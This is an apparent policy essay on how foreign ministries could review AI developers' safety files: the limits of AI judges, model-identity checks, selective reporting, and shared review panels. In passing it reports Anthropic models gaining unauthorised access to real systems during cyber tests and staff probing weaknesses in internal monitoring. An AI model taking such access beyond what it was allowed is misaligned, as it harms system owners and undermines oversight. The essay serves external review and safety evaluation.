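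The available tests of AI judgement are discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. If each pair counts as one independent judgement, the model's score is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have been only slightly better than chance.

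*FUSE* (2026) offers some evidence on a narrower task, grading test records. Three experts in chemical and biological safety and an AI judge scored the same 50 records for how safely models had behaved. The judge ranked the records in roughly the same order as the experts did (a correlation of 0.78), but its scores averaged 23.8 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the gap was largest for the records the experts considered least safe. A ministry could reasonably use such a judge to decide which transcripts its few specialists should read first, but should not let it decide whether a model had passed. One expert's scores averaged about 11 points below those of the other two, so a single human reader is not a perfect standard either.

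Using AI to read the files also creates a confidentiality problem, because the best models belong to the companies whose files the ministry would be checking. If the ministry sent a confidential OpenAI file to an Anthropic model over the internet, it would be giving OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. It could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but that model would be weaker, and its developer might be based in a state with an interest in the outcome of the assessment.

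### Is it the same model?

Reading a file carefully does not help if it describes a different model from the one people will use. In early 2026 METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary, the companies themselves vouched for which models they had shared, and could have left the exercise without anyone announcing it. If a specialist group working with the developers had to take their word for which models it was examining, a foreign ministry would probably have to as well.

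Proofs based on a fingerprint of the weights could one day show whether the released model is the one that was assessed. Until they are practical, a receiving state could compare the model's scores before and after release. It would first send the home state 400 harmless questions and ask for the model's score, then put 400 similar questions to the public version after release. Suppose the model scored 60% the first time and 68% the second. If the model were unchanged, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

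The gap would justify questioning the developer but not accusing it, because it might have trained the model a little more and neglected to report the extra training. Matching scores would be only mildly reassuring, because a developer can make a model much better at hacking without greatly changing its general knowledge, and the harmless questions might miss the change that matters most. The state should therefore include some computer security questions that are safe to share.

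The comparison is impossible if the developer never releases the model. Anthropic's August report covers a model it calls only "Model 2", which a foreign reader could not look up or test. For such models, the receiving state would need an inspector inside the developer to compare the tested version with the one the company's staff were using.

### Are the bad results there?

Leaving out results can mislead a reader as badly as changing the model, even if every reported number is correct. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. A developer tests it ten times, on 50 new tasks each time, and reports only the lowest score. On average, that score will be about 12%. A reader could discover the problem only by learning about the other nine runs.

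The usual remedy in medical research is to register a study before it starts, and AI testers could do the same. The developer would send the home state a numbered list of its planned tests, and the file would have to account for every test on the list, including any that broke down or that the developer stopped early. A foreign reader who saw results for tests 1 to 14 and 16 to 30 would know to ask about test 15. But a developer could try a test privately, see a bad result and never register the test. An inspector with access to the company's computer logs might notice, but a reader with only the file would not.

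A developer can also omit results by accident. On 30 July 2026, after an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

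The episode is a good argument for outside review even when the reviewers find nothing themselves, because preparing for them made the company look again. It also shows how little a receiving state could check by hand, since one person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 85 working years to read all 9.2 million. A state would have to trust the developer's own model, run a different one, or read a small random sample, which would probably miss a single incident among millions.

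### Making up for weak capacity

Neighbouring countries could share a team of reviewers. If twenty African states each paid for two specialists, they would have forty, slightly more than the hypothetical workload requires. The team could also build up the background knowledge that METR used when a company's argument was weak. But a shared team would concentrate secrets in one place that many governments can influence. METR reports two notable security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer would want to know that a new regional body could protect itself at least as well as METR.

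A joint panel would put foreign specialists beside those of the home state, as the review of the 737 MAX did. Its members could question the developer's engineers directly, which is much faster than writing to a ministry. The best current model of such access is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a private group. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. The company also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. But METR has this access at Anthropic's invitation, which the company could withdraw. It is also hard to imagine an American company giving foreign officials as much freedom, particularly after the White House restricted British testing. The panel's members would also need to be able to publish disagreements, because pressure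 for consensus could otherwise leave only the mildest criticisms.

Repeating a sample of the tests takes fewer people than reading the whole file. Suppose six of the file's 60 test results are seriously wrong. A team that repeated ten tests, chosen at random, would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six. It could do better by choosing the tests that the safety case depends on most. In early 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported similar results at OpenAI after two people had worked there for three weeks. Such work takes a small fraction of the effort of a full review and tests a safeguard that other countries would rely on.

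One argument against repeating tests is that they can be unsafe. AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, and its test of Mythos 5 still affected outsiders. A new institute with a misconfigured network could cause more harm. Repeating the tests on the home state's machines would be safer, but the home state would then know exactly what the visitors had checked.

Wealthier governments could also help others build institutes. The World Internet Conference wants more countries to have access to evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies. Such help is probably the best long-term remedy, and much of that material is harmless to share. But it is slow, and experienced staff may leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies. If the home state pays for the training, the new reviewers may learn to look for the dangers that worry the home state and miss those facing their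 own country.

For now, most states without an institute would probably rely on an ally's. This costs almost nothing, and a short note from AISI might be more useful to a small ministry than a thousand pages from a developer. But the ally can lose its access, as Britain did for several weeks in 2026, and it may withhold a finding to protect its relations with the home state. It will also have assessed the file with its own hospitals and banks in mind. A state that relies on an ally should therefore have a few specialists who can ask which tests the ally repeated, what it was not allowed to see, and whether its conclusion would change for a country with older computers.
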